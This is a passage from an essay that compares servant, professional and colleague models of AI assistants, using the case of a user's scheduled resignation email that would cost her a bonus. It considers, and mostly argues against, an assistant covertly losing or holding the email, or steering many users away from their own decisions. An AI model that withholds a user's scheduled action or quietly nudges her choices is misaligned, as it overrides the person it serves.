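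### Trying a professional and a colleague instead

Companies can easily change the label without changing much else. Lingel and Crawford note that every American secretary, stenographer and typist was a man in 1880, and that 74 per cent were women by 1900. The job had often led to management for men, but it offered women no advancement, although they still had to keep secrets and foresee what the boss would need. Software called a "secretary" or "chief of staff" could likewise still be a servant in practice.

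Two other models, the professional and the colleague, differ in substance from the servant. A professional, such as a solicitor or a doctor, owes the client a duty of care, which means using reasonable skill to protect the client's interests in the matter at hand. A colleague is more or less an equal and may disagree.

At half past eleven one night, Ruth writes an email resigning from her job and schedules it for eight the next morning. Her assistant can read her mail, including her contract. Under the contract, she will lose a £6,000 bonus if she gives notice before the end of the month, nine days away. She hasn't asked the assistant for anything.

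Servants who noticed the problem would find it awkward to mention because of their rank, so they would resort to silence, hints or tricks. A footman trained on Beeton would post the letter and say nothing. A lady's maid who was fond of Ruth might leave the contract on her breakfast tray, open at the right page, without comment, while Jeeves would make sure the letter got lost.

If Ruth had asked a solicitor to check only the wording of the letter, the solicitor would still have to tell her about the bonus. The solicitor would explain the clause, make sure she understood it, and then let her resign if she still wanted to. The decision is hers, and she may have a new job that starts on Monday and pays far more. The solicitor's approach is close to what OpenAI asks of its models.

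The professional model handles Ruth's case best, but it depends on a defined scope, which the assistant lacks. A solicitor helping Ruth buy a flat would never have seen her employment contract and would have no duty to advise on it. If an assistant that has read everything had to protect her interests in all of it, it would also advise her on her cholesterol, her pension and her brother's loan. Ruth would need to give her assistant something like a solicitor's engagement letter, which sets out what the client wants help with. She might ask it to mention money she is about to lose but not to comment on her health.

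A colleague might tell Ruth, "It's nearly midnight, and you're furious. Don't send it," which neither of the others would say. This could be the most valuable help of all, particularly if she is about to do something worse than lose a bonus. But the colleague may also want her to stay because he would otherwise have to take over her clients. She knows this and can discount his advice. She can also remind him that he wrote the same letter last spring, but she knows nothing comparable about an assistant that has read years of her mail.

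Scale makes the colleague's frankness riskier too. One man who dislikes change may talk a friend out of resigning. If an assistant had the same leaning and talked one in fifty out of resigning among 100,000 users who were about to do so, 2,000 people would stay in jobs they had decided to leave. A colleague who loses the argument can also refuse to help, complain to the boss or resign. Calling software a colleague because it sometimes disagrees credits it with an independence it doesn't have. This is a stronger form of Phan's objection to the servant comparison.

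The hardest question in Ruth's case is what the assistant should do if she goes to bed before anyone tells her about the bonus. Holding the email until she wakes would be easy to undo, unlike sending it. If Ruth had left a letter with a solicitor to send, the solicitor might reasonably wait an hour and telephone her. But Ruth scheduled this email herself, so an assistant that stopped it would be more like a neighbour who takes a letter out of the postbox because he has guessed its contents. The assistant would do better to send her two lines about the bonus at 11.31, while she is probably still awake.
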